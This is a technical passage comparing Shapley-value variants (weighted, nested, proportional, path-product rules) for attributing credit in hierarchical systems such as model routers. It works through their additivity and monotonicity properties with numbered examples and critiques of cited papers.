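A compromise is to give larger groups more weight. The weighted Shapley value divides the credit in each unanimity game in proportion to fixed weights instead of equally. Levy and McLean applied it to games with groups in 1989. The obvious weight for a group is its number of leaves. In Q, $A$ then has a weight of 2 and $B$ a weight of 1, so $A$ gets 2/3 and $B$ gets 1/3. The two leaves in $A$ split its share equally, so every leaf gets 1/3 again.

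Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2008), in *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure*, characterize this rule and the Owen value with seven axioms each, only one of which differs. The six shared axioms include efficiency, linearity and symmetry within groups. The seventh fixes the shares only in the game that is worth 1 when every leaf is present and 0 otherwise. In that game, the size-weighted rule gives each of the $n$ leaves $1/n$, while the Owen value gives each of the $m$ groups $1/m$.

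The compromise does not restore leaf symmetry in general. Groups $A$ and $B$ are both necessary in Game P too, so $A$ again gets 2/3. Component 1 receives all of it because component 2 is null.

| Rule | Game P | Game Q | Equal scores for interchangeable leaves | Equal totals for interchangeable groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Shapley value | $(1/2,\,0,\,1/2)$ | $(1/3,\,1/3,\,1/3)$ | Always | Not always |
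| Nested Shapley value | $(1/2,\,0,\,1/2)$ | $(1/4,\,1/4,\,1/2)$ | Within a group | If they have the same parent |
| Size-weighted value | $(2/3,\,0,\,1/3)$ | $(1/3,\,1/3,\,1/3)$ | Within a group | If they have the same size |

Components 1 and 3 are interchangeable in P, yet component 1 gets twice as much credit because a useless component shares its group. The owner of component 1 could easily exploit this by adding more useless components. With nine instead of one, $A$ would get 10/11 of the credit.

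Kalai and Samet justify size weights using a modified game in which each group produces nothing unless all its members are present. Adding up the flat scores in this modified game gives each group exactly its size-weighted total. The modification turns Game P into Game Q, so in P size weights wrongly credit $A$ as if component 2 were indispensable. Size weights are therefore reasonable when every member of a group is necessary to it. No fixed weights could reproduce the flat totals in both games, because $A$ must count the same as $B$ in P and twice as much in Q.

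Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga also examine a variant that gives $(7/12,\,1/12,\,1/3)$ in P. Component 1 would get 1/2 if component 2 were absent, and the two members share the extra 1/6 equally. They cite the Basque Parliament elected in 2001 to show that null players can matter. A party with three of the 75 seats joined the government there although its votes could never change an outcome. The example is a better argument for changing the game than for giving null players a share, because if the party was useful, the voting game left out whatever made it useful.

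### Path products that ignore the grouping

A path product might seem bound to depend on the tree, but it need not. Give each leaf $i$ a positive number $\lambda_i$, and let $\Lambda(g)$ be the total for the leaves under $g$. Suppose each local share is the child's total divided by its parent's. Along a path $g_0,g_1,\dots,g_d$ from the root to leaf $i$, the product is

$$\frac{\Lambda(g_1)}{\Lambda(g_0)}\cdot\frac{\Lambda(g_2)}{\Lambda(g_1)}\cdots\frac{\Lambda(g_d)}{\Lambda(g_{d-1})}=\frac{\lambda_i}{\Lambda(N)}.$$

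Every intermediate total cancels, and the groups disappear from the answer.

On any single tree, every path product with positive shares has this form, because the leaf scores can serve as the $\lambda_i$. The condition therefore restricts path products only when the tree varies. A path product does not depend on the grouping exactly when the same $\lambda_i$ work for every tree.

Flat Shapley values meet this condition when they are positive. The proportional group value does not, because each group's share comes from the group game. In Q, that share is 1/2, but cancellation would require 2/3.

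Learned routing weights do not meet the condition either. Components with success rates of 70%, 30% and 37% settle at scores of 0.42, 0.18 and 0.40 when the first two form a group. If the last two form the group instead, the same equilibrium formula gives about 0.69, 0.15 and 0.16, so component 3 loses more than half its credit even though its success rate is unchanged.

Ertemel (2026), in *Recovering Weighted Shapley Values from Position Preferences*, studies the corresponding condition for games. For any subgroup of the required components in a unanimity game, each member's share must equal the subgroup's total share multiplied by the share that member would get if only the subgroup were required. For example, if three components get 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the first two must get 3/5 and 2/5 in a game that requires only those two.

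Ertemel proves that among linear, efficient rules that give null players nothing and never give a negative share in a unanimity game, the weighted Shapley values are exactly the ones that satisfy this condition. The weights belong to leaves, not groups. The family also includes rules with priority classes, in which a component gets nothing if a higher-ranked one is also necessary. The nested value fails the condition because it gives components 2 and 3 credit in a ratio of one to two in Q, but equal credit when only those two are necessary.

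Adding leaf symmetry makes all the weights equal and leaves only the flat value. Without a tree, one can still favour component 3 by weighting it more heavily. Giving it twice the weight of each other component produces $(1/4,\,1/4,\,1/2)$ in Q, the same as the nested value, but $(1/3,\,0,\,2/3)$ in P. Ertemel also shows that comparing components in pairs is enough to recover the weights, and that one can then use larger games to test whether they are consistent.

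### Logarithmic shares

*Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, September 2026) contains a theorem that answers a similar question about multiplication. Relevance propagation starts from a network's output and works backwards, dividing the credit at each operation. For $y=ab$, it needs a rule for the share $w(a,b)$ that goes to $a$, with the rest going to $b$.

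Equal splitting depends on where one puts the brackets. Computing $abc$ as $(ab)c$ gives the three factors $(1/4,\,1/4,\,1/2)$, the same numbers as the nested value in Q, while $a(bc)$ gives $(1/2,\,1/4,\,1/4)$. Xiong and colleagues prove that, for factors greater than 1, the only continuous and symmetric rule that ignores the brackets is

$$w(a,b)=\frac{\log a}{\log a+\log b}.$$

The proof begins with $N$ copies of the same factor $t$. Any two neighbours can be paired directly by a suitable choice of brackets, and symmetry then gives them equal shares. Since the shares must not depend on the brackets, every copy always gets $1/N$. If $m+n$ copies are split into a block of $m$ and a block of $n$, the first block must therefore get $w(t^m,t^n)=m/(m+n)$, which is the logarithmic formula. This proves the formula for every pair $a,b$ whose logarithms have a rational ratio, and continuity extends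 it to all other pairs. Conversely, the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so when the shares along a path are multiplied, the intermediate sums cancel and factor $i$ gets $\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$, where $\lambda_i=\log a_i$. For example, factors of 2, 4 and 8 get shares of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 under any brackets.

The theorem requires a local rule, in which each split uses only the two numbers being multiplied. The flat Shapley value also treats factors symmetrically and ignores the brackets, but it can differ from the logarithmic rule because the total it gives a group may depend on the group's separate factors as well as their product. The logarithmic rule is undefined for zero or negative factors, and it also fails when positive factors multiply to 1.

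For their own networks, Xiong and colleagues give up symmetry. The operations in these networks multiply a vector of features by a scaling factor, and they assign all the credit to the vector, so splitting the scaling into several steps does not change the attribution.

### Regrouping the same models

Armstrong measured how much the grouping affects the scores from learned routing weights. The original tree sorts the 18 language models into tiers by their quality on LiveCodeBench. With this tree, the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.739 with the models' pass rates. When Armstrong randomly shuffled the models across the tiers ten times, the average fell to 0.507. This means that about 38 of the 153 pairs of models were in the wrong order, instead of 20.

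The shuffling also halved the spread between the tiers' shares, from 0.279 to 0.142, as it should, because tiers with a random mixture of models differ less in quality.

In a second experiment, Armstrong ran the models on five coding benchmarks, first with the LiveCodeBench tiers and then with tiers based on each benchmark's own pass rates.

| Benchmark | Correlation with LiveCodeBench tiers | Correlation with the benchmark's own tiers |
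|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.105 | 0.476 |
| MBPP | 0.418 | 0.561 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.289 | 0.370 |
| CodeContests | 0.319 | 0.385 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.739 | 0.715 |

The effect is largest on HumanEval, where the scores were almost useless for identifying good models when the tiers were wrong. Results on LiveCodeBench were slightly worse with new tiers, but both of its trees come from results on the same benchmark, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

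These correlations measure agreement with a ranking by pass rate, and the new tiers come from that same ranking, so they give the router part of the answer before it starts. Armstrong partly addresses this by building tiers from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and reports that the scores still agreed well with the coding results, though this still measures agreement with a quality ranking.

Armstrong accepts the dependence on grouping because the scores describe the hierarchy that the system uses. A high correlation therefore does not show that a grouping is right. An operator who buys models vendor by vendor needs scores for vendors, even if a tree sorted by strength would match the pass rates better.

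## Why multiplied shares can fail additivity

Scores that always sum to 1 can't be additive. If they were, the scores in the sum of two games would total 2, but they total 1 there too. Armstrong's path products therefore fail additivity. The Shapley value also fails it when the scores are divided by $v(N)$, so we can learn little from this failure about the effect of multiplying shares.

Armstrong's method doesn't take a game as input either. Its input is the weights of a router, and there is no obvious way to add two sets of weights. Armstrong gives roughly this reason for the failure, calling additivity "specific to coalition value decomposition". To find out whether multiplying shares loses additivity, we need a version of the axiom that applies to shares.

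### Averaging shares

Van den Brink and van der Laan (2001) supply one in *A Class of Consistent Share Functions For Games in Coalition Structure*. Write $\rho_i(v)$ for component $i$'s share, and choose a number $\mu(v)$ for how heavily each game counts. A rule is $\mu$-additive if

$$\mu(v+w)\,\rho_i(v+w)=\mu(v)\,\rho_i(v)+\mu(w)\,\rho_i(w).$$

Summing over all components shows that $\mu$ must be additive, so $\mu(v+w)=\mu(v)+\mu(w)$. The share in the combined game is then an average of the shares in $v$ and $w$, weighted by $\mu(v)$ and $\mu(w)$.

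When $\mu(v)=v(N)$, this is Shapley's axiom written in terms of shares, as Álvarez-Mozos, van den Brink and colleagues (2013) point out in *Share functions for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation*. Van den Brink and van der Laan had identified Shapley's axiom with $\mu=1$, which looks like a mistake because their own theorem rules out a constant $\mu$.

A learned router satisfies a version of this condition, though with unexpected weights. Suppose a router has two children, and half of its tasks are text and half are code. The first child succeeds on 90% of text tasks and 20% of code tasks, and the second succeeds on 50% of text tasks and 60% of code tasks. If each task type has its own router, the equilibrium weights are as follows.

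| Tasks | Success rates | Equilibrium weights |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.90, 0.50 | 0.833, 0.167 |
| Code only | 0.20, 0.60 | 0.333, 0.667 |
| Average of the two routers | – | 0.583, 0.417 |
| One router for both types | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.500, 0.500 |

Averaging the two routers' weights makes the first child look better, although both children succeed on 55% of tasks overall. Their success rates differ by 40 percentage points on each type of task, but this gap affects the weights more on text. The weights depend on the children's shares of the failures, and the same gap changes those shares more when failures are rare.

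The correct average weights each type by the children's total failure rate, which is 0.6 for text and 1.2 for code. For the first child this gives $(0.6\times0.833+1.2\times0.333)/1.8=0.5$, the correct value. The same correction works for any number of children, as long as the interiority condition holds for each type, because multiplying the equilibrium weight by the total failure rate gives an expression linear in the failure rates. So an operator who keeps separate routers should not combine their scores by counting tasks.

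This correction works only for a single router. In a deeper tree, a group's success rate depends on how its own router divides the work, and that division changes when the types are pooled.

### Adding Games P and Q

For rules that take a game as input, multiplying the shares by $v(N)$ makes them sum to $v(N)$ again, and the original additivity axiom applies. Games P and Q are enough to distinguish the nested Shapley value from the proportional group value, which splits each group's Shapley value in proportion to its members' flat scores.

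| Rule | Game P | Game Q | Sum of the two | Game P + Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Shapley value | $(1/2,\,0,\,1/2)$ | $(1/3,\,1/3,\,1/3)$ | $(5/6,\,1/3,\,5/6)$ | $(5/6,\,1/3,\,5/6)$ |
| Nested Shapley value | $(1/2,\,0,\,1/2)$ | $(1/4,\,1/4,\,1/2)$ | $(3/4,\,1/4,\,1)$ | $(3/4,\,1/4,\,1)$ |
| Proportional group value | $(1/2,\,0,\,1/2)$ | $(1/4,\,1/4,\,1/2)$ | $(3/4,\,1/4,\,1)$ | $(5/7,\,2/7,\,1)$ |

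The nested and proportional rules give the same scores on P and on Q. In P + Q, both give group $A$ a total of 1. The proportional rule then divides this total in the ratio of the flat scores, 5/6 to 1/3, which is 5 to 2. Component 1 gets 5/7, which is 1/28 less than the sum of its scores in P and Q, and component 2 gets 1/28 more than the sum of its own.

To derive the general size of this gap, take a leaf $i$ in some group and two games $v$ and $w$. Let $F_v$ be the group's Shapley value in the group game, $\Phi_v$ the sum of the flat scores of the group's members, and $r_v=\varphi_i(v)/\Phi_v$ the leaf's share of the group. The leaf's score is $F_v r_v$ in $v$ and $F_w r_w$ in $w$.

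In the combined game the group gets $F_v+F_w$, because the Shapley value of the group game is additive. The flat scores are additive too, so the leaf's new share is

$$r_{v+w}=\frac{\Phi_v r_v+\Phi_w r_w}{\Phi_v+\Phi_w}=L\,r_v+(1-L)\,r_w,\qquad L=\frac{\Phi_v}{\Phi_v+\Phi_w}.$$

For the scores to add, the share would have to be $M r_v+(1-M)r_w$ instead, with $M=F_v/(F_v+F_w)$. The score in the combined game therefore exceeds the sum of the separate scores by

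$$(F_v+F_w)\,(L-M)\,(r_v-r_w).$$

In the sum P + Q, group $A$ has $F=1/2$ in each game, so $M=1/2$. Its flat totals are 1/2 in P and 2/3 in Q, so $L=3/7$. Component 1's share of the group is 1 in P and 1/2 in Q. The additivity gap is therefore $1\times(3/7-1/2)\times(1-1/2)=-1/28$.

The gap is zero when the leaf has the same share of its group in both games, or when $L=M$, which means that the group's flat total and its value in the group game change by the same factor from one game to the other. A group with one member never has a gap, which is why component 3's scores add up. The gaps within a group always sum to zero because the members' shares sum to 1 in each game, so the rule is additive for groups and can fail only for the individual members within them.

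The gap can be much larger than 1/28. Suppose $A$ still has two members, $B$ now has nine, and there are two tasks, each worth 1. The first needs component 1 and all nine members of $B$, and the second needs component 2 and one particular member of $B$. If the tasks are scored separately, components 1 and 2 each get 1/2 for the task that needs them. If the tasks are scored together, the components' flat scores are 1/10 and 1/2, so the proportional rule divides $A$'s total of 1 into 1/6 and 5/6. Component 1 loses two thirds of its credit because its task needs more members of $B$. The nested value gives both components 1/2 in either case.

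Applying the proportional rule to each task separately and adding the results guarantees additivity across the listed tasks, but the scores then depend on how the benchmark divides its work into tasks. If the benchmark's designers had written these two tasks as one task in two parts, component 1's score would fall from 1/2 to 1/6, even though every coalition would achieve the same results.

### The nested value is also a path product

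Any refinement-consistent rule can be written as a product of shares if no group's total is zero, so multiplication doesn't cause the gap. Dividing each node's score by its parent's score gives local shares that sum to 1 at every group, and multiplying $v(N)$ by the shares along a path gives back the leaf's score. For the nested value in P + Q, $A$ has half of the total and component 1 has three quarters of $A$, so component 1 gets $2\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac34=\tfrac34$.

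This argument is a bit cheap, since it works out the shares from scores that someone already has. Van den Brink and van der Laan describe a product whose factors can be calculated first. A member's nested share is its group's Shapley share in the group game, multiplied by the member's Shapley share in Owen's inner game $w_k$. The inner game's total $w_k(G_k)$ is the group's Shapley value in the group game, so it cancels:

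$$\frac{\mathrm{Sh}_k(\text{group game})}{v(N)}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Sh}_i(w_k)}{w_k(G_k)}=\frac{\mathrm{Sh}_i(w_k)}{v(N)}.$$

Multiplying by $v(N)$ leaves $\mathrm{Sh}_i(w_k)$, which is additive because the inner game for $v+w$ is the sum of the inner games for $v$ and $w$.

Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues prove the same for trees of any depth. The children of each group play a separate game, whose total equals the group's Shapley value in the game one level up. When the shares are multiplied, each denominator cancels the numerator above it, so the product is the leaf's last Shapley value divided by $v(N)$. They also make multiplication an axiom. A rule must be the nested Shapley value if it satisfies the null-player, symmetry and additivity axioms on systems with no groups, and multiplies the shares from these particular games on other trees.

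The nested and proportional rules are both products, but they divide by different quantities. An example from van den Brink and van der Laan shows the difference. A game with four components has value 1 when component 1 is present with at least one other. Components 1 and 2 form a group, and 3 and 4 stand alone. The group has value 1 by itself, so it gets all the credit under either rule.

In the inner game, component 1 is worth 2/3 alone, component 2 is worth nothing alone, and together they are worth 1, which is the group's value. The nested value is therefore 5/6 for component 1 and 1/6 for component 2. Their flat scores are 3/4 and 1/12, which sum to 5/6. The proportional rule divides each score by this sum to get shares of 9/10 and 1/10, which are higher than the flat scores. In another game, the flat scores might sum to more than the group's value, and the rule would lower them instead.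 Additivity fails because the size of this correction varies from game to game.

Written out in full, the proportional score in the combined game is

$$(F_v+F_w)\cdot\frac{\Phi_v r_v+\Phi_w r_w}{\Phi_v+\Phi_w}.$$

Expanding the product gives cross terms such as $F_v\Phi_w r_w$, which divide the group's credit from $v$ among its members according to their importance in $w$. If the normaliser is the group's own value, $\Phi=F$, the factor $F_v+F_w$ cancels and these cross terms disappear.

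The condition that no group's total is zero matters. In the game P − Q, the nested value is $(1/4,\,-1/4,\,0)$, so $A$'s total is zero but its members' scores are not. No path product can reproduce this, because every path into $A$ would include a factor of zero. Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only monotonic games, where every member of a group with a total of zero also has a score of zero.

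### Other ways to pick the wrong denominator

Rescaling can break additivity even when there is no tree, and so no shares to multiply down a path. The Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, is additive but doesn't always sum to $v(N)$, so people who use it to divide $v(N)$ often rescale it. In P the Banzhaf values are $(1/2,\,0,\,1/2)$, which need no rescaling. In Q they are 1/4 each, which rescale to 1/3 each. In P + Q they are $(3/4,\,1/4,\,3/4)$, which sum to 7/4. Rescaling these to a total of 2 gives $(6/7,\,2/7,\,6/7)$ instead of $(5/6,\,1/3,\,5/6)$, the sum of the rescaled values for P and Q.

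Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016) deliberately give up additivity in *The proportional Shapley value and an application*. Their rule splits each unanimity block in proportion to its members' stand-alone values instead of equally. With two components, each gets a share of $v(N)$ proportional to its stand-alone value. The rule has a similar name to the proportional group value but involves no groups.

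They apply it to farmers who own different amounts of land and produce more by working together. Suppose that in one year the first of two farmers owns three quarters of the land. The farmers would produce 3 and 1 alone, and they produce 8 together, so the rule gives them 6 and 2, in proportion to their land. The ordinary Shapley value gives 5 and 3.

The next year, each farmer owns half the land and would produce 2 alone. Together they produce 12, so each gets 6. Over the two years, the first farmer receives 12 and the second 8. But if they settle both years at once, their stand-alone outputs are 5 and 3, and the rule divides the total of 20 into 12.5 and 7.5. The gap formula gives the same difference of 0.5 when total output replaces the group's value and the sum of stand-alone outputs replaces the flat total.

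Béal and colleagues prove that the rule is still linear across games in which the stand-alone values are in the same proportions. It loses additivity in general but responds to changes in ownership, which seems a reasonable trade for land. A weighted Shapley value with fixed weights of 3 and 1 is additive and would also give 6 and 2 in the first year. But it would give 8 and 4 in the second year, when the farmers own equal amounts of land.

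The trade-off is harder to see in *From Points to Coalitions* (Xiao, Dou and colleagues, 2025), which describes its method as approximately satisfying all four Shapley axioms, including additivity. The method values training data by clustering the examples into a tree. Each cluster is assigned a budget from a Shapley calculation, which is then divided among its sub-clusters in proportion to their stand-alone values, with negative values counted as zero.

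Reusing the farmers' numbers shows that this step isn't additive. A parent with a budget of 8 and children worth 3 and 1 on their own passes down 6 and 2. A parent with a budget of 12 and children worth 2 each passes down 6 and 6. These shares add up to 12 and 8, but combining the two games before dividing the budget again gives 12.5 and 7.5. This example uses no sampling, so running more permutations would not shrink the gap. The "ideal" scores in the paper's error analysis come from the same top-down procedure with exact Shapley calculations, so closeness to them is not evidence of additivity.

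### Fixing the shares in advance

Multiplied shares are safe if they don't depend on the game at all. Forré and Jansma (2025) construct a rule of this kind in *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions*. They draw a graph whose nodes are the single components and whichever coalitions are under consideration, with arrows leading from smaller coalitions to larger ones. Each node has a synergy, which is the part of its value that the nodes below it don't account for. The rule divides each synergy among the components according to the number of paths that lead from each component to that node:

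$$\mathrm{Sh}_i(v)=\sum_{y}\frac{\text{paths from } i \text{ to } y}{\text{all paths from components to } y}\cdot\text{synergy}(y).$$

The scores are linear in $v$ because the synergies are linear in $v$ and the path counts depend only on the graph. If the graph contains every coalition, each member of a coalition has the same number of paths to it, and the scores equal the flat Shapley values.

On a graph that contains only the nodes of a tree, the result differs from both the flat and the nested value. If components 1 and 2 lead to $A$, and $A$ and component 3 lead to the whole system $N$, each component has one path to $N$ and so gets a third of $N$'s synergy. In Q this agrees with the flat value. But P and Q are indistinguishable on this graph because it omits the coalition of 1 and 3, so component 2 also gets 1/3 in P. The rule is linear and takes little computation, but it can give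 a share to a null player when only coalitions missing from the graph would show that the player contributes nothing.

Forré and Jansma derive the rule from three axioms. The first is linearity. The second requires that, in graphs with no intermediate nodes, each synergy be split by the number of arrows. The third requires that removing a coalition with zero synergy leave everyone's score unchanged if the removal preserves the number of paths. Efficiency, symmetry and a null-player property follow from these axioms.

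The third axiom is the one a supporter of the nested value would reject. In Q, group $A$ achieves nothing by itself and has zero synergy. Removing it leaves three components that each lead directly to $N$, and nobody would object to giving each of them 1/3. The axiom then requires the same shares with $A$ in place, but the nested value gives component 3 half of the credit because it counts $A$ as one unit.

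### Propagating credit through a series of models

Many systems run models in sequence. A bank's loan model may use a credit score calculated by another company's model, and neither institution will share its model. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* handles this case by multiplication. It first attributes the last model's output to that model's inputs. It then divides each input's credit by the change in that input relative to a reference case, and multiplies the result by the earlier model's attributions for the same change. Each institution needs access only to its own model.

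The method is linear in the last model if the attributions calculated for that model are linear in it. This is because the factors that the earlier models and the reference case contribute are constants when both are held fixed. For example, if the bank averages two loan models that use the same credit score, the propagated attributions for the averaged model are the average of those for the two models.

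Changing the earlier models is different, because the denominator is then the change in an intermediate number, which need not be related to the group's value. Suppose the first model combines components 1 and 2 into a number $p$, which is 1 with component 1 alone, 0 with component 2 alone and 4 with both. The last model returns $\sqrt p$ when component 3 is present and 0 otherwise. The whole system then has the same values as P + Q.

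With exact Shapley values at each stage, $p$ and component 3 each get 1 out of a total of 2. The first model's output of 4 is split into 2.5 for component 1 and 1.5 for component 2, so the propagated scores are $(5/8,\,3/8,\,1)$. Suppose the first model instead takes the square root itself and passes on 1 or 2 rather than 1 or 4. The system's output is unchanged for every coalition, but the scores become $(3/4,\,1/4,\,1)$, the same as the nested value. In this second version, the intermediate number is proportional to what the group contributes, so dividing by it gives the same shares as the nested value.

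Sundararajan and Najmi criticize applying the Shapley value one layer at a time in a neural network because the attributions then depend on how the network is arranged as well as on the function it calculates. They therefore lose the guarantees of Shapley's axioms. This objection is strong if the aim is to explain the function. It is weaker in the bank's case, where the division between the models reflects who owns them and no method that needs to run the whole system is available. But an auditor who relies on the method should know that the units of the intermediate score still affect the credit.

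### Two meanings of "additivity"

Papers on attribution also use "additivity" to mean that scores within a single game can be summed over components. Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh (2026) do so in *From Citations to Contributions*, which uses language models to estimate how much of a research article's contribution comes from the work it cites. They divide an article into sections and paragraphs, have a model judge the relative importance of the parts within each section, and multiply the resulting shares down the tree.

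They list additivity among the method's properties, but they define it to mean that the score of several disjoint sets of nodes is the sum of the sets' scores. They say that their properties are only analogous to Shapley's. Their additivity holds for any scores that people agree to add up and, unlike Shapley's, doesn't involve a second game. It also needs a restriction to be useful, because the whole article and its introduction are different nodes, and adding their scores counts the introduction twice.

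Another part of the same paper comes closer to Shapley's additivity axiom. Every article in a collection starts with one unit of credit, keeps the part that reflects its own contribution, and passes the rest to the articles it cites. If article $b$ keeps half of what it receives and another article passes 40% of its unit to $b$, $b$ ends up with $0.5\times(1+0.4)=0.7$. The fractions don't depend on how much credit each article starts with, so adding two sets of starting credits adds their results, as in Forré and Jansma's graphs.

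The two meanings of additivity have confused the debate over whether it is desirable. *Feature Importance* (2023) objects that importance need not be additive when features interact, but this is an objection to the first axiom on its list, which makes the scores sum to the whole, and not to the fourth, linearity across games. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) also criticizes the requirement that scores sum to the whole, calling it an "additivity constraint" and attributing it to the efficiency axiom. Removing each component of Q separately gives three scores of 1, and a critic of efficiency might accept those scores because all three components are indispensable. A path product always preserves the sum within a game but may not preserve the sum across games, so these objections apply to path products as much as to the Shapley value.

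### Is additivity worth having?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object to the additivity axiom. They argue that it suits models that are themselves sums of separate effects but has little conceptual basis for other models. They concede that attributions for additive models would lose their meaning without it. The uniqueness theorem fails without the axiom, so anyone who finds it unmotivated has no reason to regard the Shapley value as the only fair rule.

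However, some of their most persuasive examples have a different cause. In one, a model uses features A and B, and someone adds a feature C that is always identical to B. Suppose the prediction needs both A and the information in B. Before C is added, A and B score 1/2 each. Afterwards, A scores 2/3 and B and C score 1/6 each, although the predictions haven't changed. This happens because the flat value depends on how people draw the leaves, as with the bank's payment records. Grouping B and C solves the problem without giving up additivity, since the nested value is additive and gives A its original 1/2 and the two copies 1/4 each.

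The main reply to Kumar and colleagues is that the results people want to explain are often averages over tasks or reference inputs, even when the model itself is not a sum. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* gives an example with reference inputs for a network that classifies small photographs. When an all-black image was the only reference, dark pixels got very little credit even where they appeared to matter, because replacing them with black changed almost nothing. Averaging the attributions over 1,000 random training images gave much more sensible results. Under a rule that isn't additive, that average could differ from the attribution of the average game, and a user would then need a reason to prefer one of the two.

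A sceptic can accept this and still resist the full axiom. Averages only ever add games with positive weights, whereas the usual uniqueness proof also needs blocks with negative weights, as in the adventurers' game. But a step in van den Brink and van der Laan's proofs shows that positive weights are enough. They move the negative blocks to the other side of the equation. For the adventurers,

$$v+900\,u_{\{\text{Ren, Azel, Quinn}\}}=900\,u_{\{\text{Ren, Azel}\}}+400\,u_{\{\text{Ren, Quinn}\}}+600\,u_{\{\text{Azel, Quinn}\}}.$$

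In every game here, adding a person never reduces the haul. The three battles on the right give Ren 650, Azel 750 and Quinn 500. The extra battle on the left gives each of them 300, so their scores in the original game must be 350, 450 and 200, which are their Shapley values.

The sceptic's remaining option is to require additivity only for tasks that someone has actually set, since the battle worth 900 to the full party never took place. This position is coherent and allows the proportional group value with each task scored separately. However, the scores then depend on the list of tasks, and merging two tasks into one could cut a component's score from 1/2 to 1/6.

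## What monotonicity requires, and how it brings additivity back

Someone who finds additivity unconvincing may prefer monotonicity, the idea that a better component should get more credit. The word has three different meanings in the literature. Under sibling monotonicity, if two components share a router, the one with the higher success rate scores higher. Whole-tree monotonicity extends this to any two leaves. Strong monotonicity compares one component's scores in two games. If none of its marginal contributions falls from the first game to the second, its score must not fall either. Only strong monotonicity is closely connected to additivity.

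### Leaves in different branches

Once they settle, Armstrong's routing weights satisfy sibling monotonicity if the interiority condition holds, but they don't satisfy whole-tree monotonicity. Suppose one group has three leaves that each succeed on 60% of tasks, and another has two leaves that each succeed on 55%. The groups fail on 40% and 45% of tasks, so the root's equilibrium weights are $0.45/0.85=0.529$ and $0.40/0.85=0.471$. Each better leaf gets a third of the first weight, or 0.176, and each worse leaf gets half of the second, or 0.235. Each worse leaf therefore gets a third more credit than each better leaf, because fewer leaves share its group's weight.

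If every router has two children, there is a simple formula for when this happens. Ignore exploration, and let a router's children have failure rates $f_1$ and $f_2$. At equilibrium the first child's weight is $f_2/(f_1+f_2)$, and the group as a whole fails at the rate

$$F=\frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,f_1+\frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,f_2=\frac{2f_1f_2}{f_1+f_2}.$$

The first child's weight is therefore $F/(2f_1)$, its parent's failure rate divided by twice its own. When these weights are multiplied along a path, every intermediate failure rate cancels, so a leaf $i$ at depth $d$ scores

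$$a_i=\frac{F_{\text{root}}}{2^{d}f_i}.$$

Leaves at the same depth always rank in the right order, but a leaf one level higher gets twice the credit for the same failure rate. That is why component 3, with a success rate of 37%, earlier scored almost as much as component 1, with 70%.

In a different example from Armstrong, leaves 1 and 2 form one group and each succeed 90% of the time, while leaves 3 and 4 form another and succeed 80% and 10% of the time. Leaf 3 gets about 82% of its group's weight because leaf 4 is so weak, while leaf 1 gets only half of its group's weight. If the root gives the two groups equal weight, leaf 3 scores 0.41 and leaf 1 scores 0.25. Leaf 3 wrongly outranks leaf 1 as long as the first group's weight is less than about 1.64 times the second's.

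However, all four leaves are at the same depth and every router has two children, so the formula rules out this reversal once the root has settled too. Leaf 1 then scores 0.38, twice leaf 3's score. The example works only if the root is still far from equilibrium when the routers below it have settled. This is unlikely, since Armstrong found in another test that weights near the root settle first.

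Balanced subtrees, one condition that Armstrong suggests might preserve the order across branches, are not enough when groups have three members. Suppose three leaves in one group each succeed on 60% of tasks, and those in the other succeed on 58%, 40% and 40%. With every router at equilibrium, the 58% leaf scores higher (0.211) than each 60% leaf (0.187). Armstrong's proposition on monotonicity covers leaves that "share a root-to-leaf path structure", which could be read to include leaves at the same depth of a balanced tree. This example shows that the proposition is only safe to apply to siblings.

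Armstrong also ran the routers on balanced trees with three children per router and evenly spaced success rates. The rank correlation between scores and success rates was 1.00 for a tree with one level, and 0.71, 0.72 and 0.67 for trees with two, three and four levels. The one-level tree had only three leaves, all siblings, so it was an easy test. Some of the errors in the deeper trees probably came from fluctuating weights, and the experiment doesn't separate these from errors that would remain at equilibrium.

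### Young's theorem

Young (1982) introduced strong monotonicity in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 1985. Nimrod Megiddo had earlier proposed a weaker condition, that nobody's score should fall if $v(N)$ rises and every smaller coalition's value stays the same. Strong monotonicity also covers changes in the values of smaller coalitions. Megiddo showed that the nucleolus, another rule for dividing a game's value, fails even the weaker condition.

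Monotonicity implies marginality, which requires a component's score to depend only on its own marginal contributions. If a component has the same marginal contributions in two games, its score in each game must be at least as high as in the other, so the two scores are equal.

Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. The proof needs only marginality in place of strong monotonicity. A short version starts as Shapley's own proof does, by writing the game as a weighted sum of unanimity games, or blocks. It then uses induction on the number of blocks in the sum.

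With no blocks, the game is zero everywhere. All components are interchangeable and their scores sum to zero, so each gets zero. A null player in any other game has the same marginal contributions as in this one, all zero, so by marginality it also gets zero. The null-player axiom therefore follows from the others.

Suppose the rule agrees with the Shapley value on all games with fewer blocks than $v$. Take a component $i$ that at least one block does not require, and delete every block that doesn't require $i$. Those blocks add the same amount to a coalition's value with or without $i$, so deleting them changes neither $i$'s marginal contributions nor its score. The resulting game has fewer blocks than $v$, so this score is $i$'s Shapley value.

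Every block requires all the remaining components, if there are any. These components are interchangeable, because the game is worth nothing if any of them is missing. By symmetry they get equal shares of the value left after the other components' shares, as they do under the Shapley value.

The game P + Q has two blocks, one requiring components 1 and 3 and the other requiring all three. Deleting the first block leaves Game Q, where component 2 gets 1/3 by symmetry, so it also gets 1/3 in P + Q. Components 1 and 3 split the remaining 5/3 equally, which gives $(5/6,\,1/3,\,5/6)$. We get this result without assuming that scores add, and it equals the sum of the Shapley values in P and Q.

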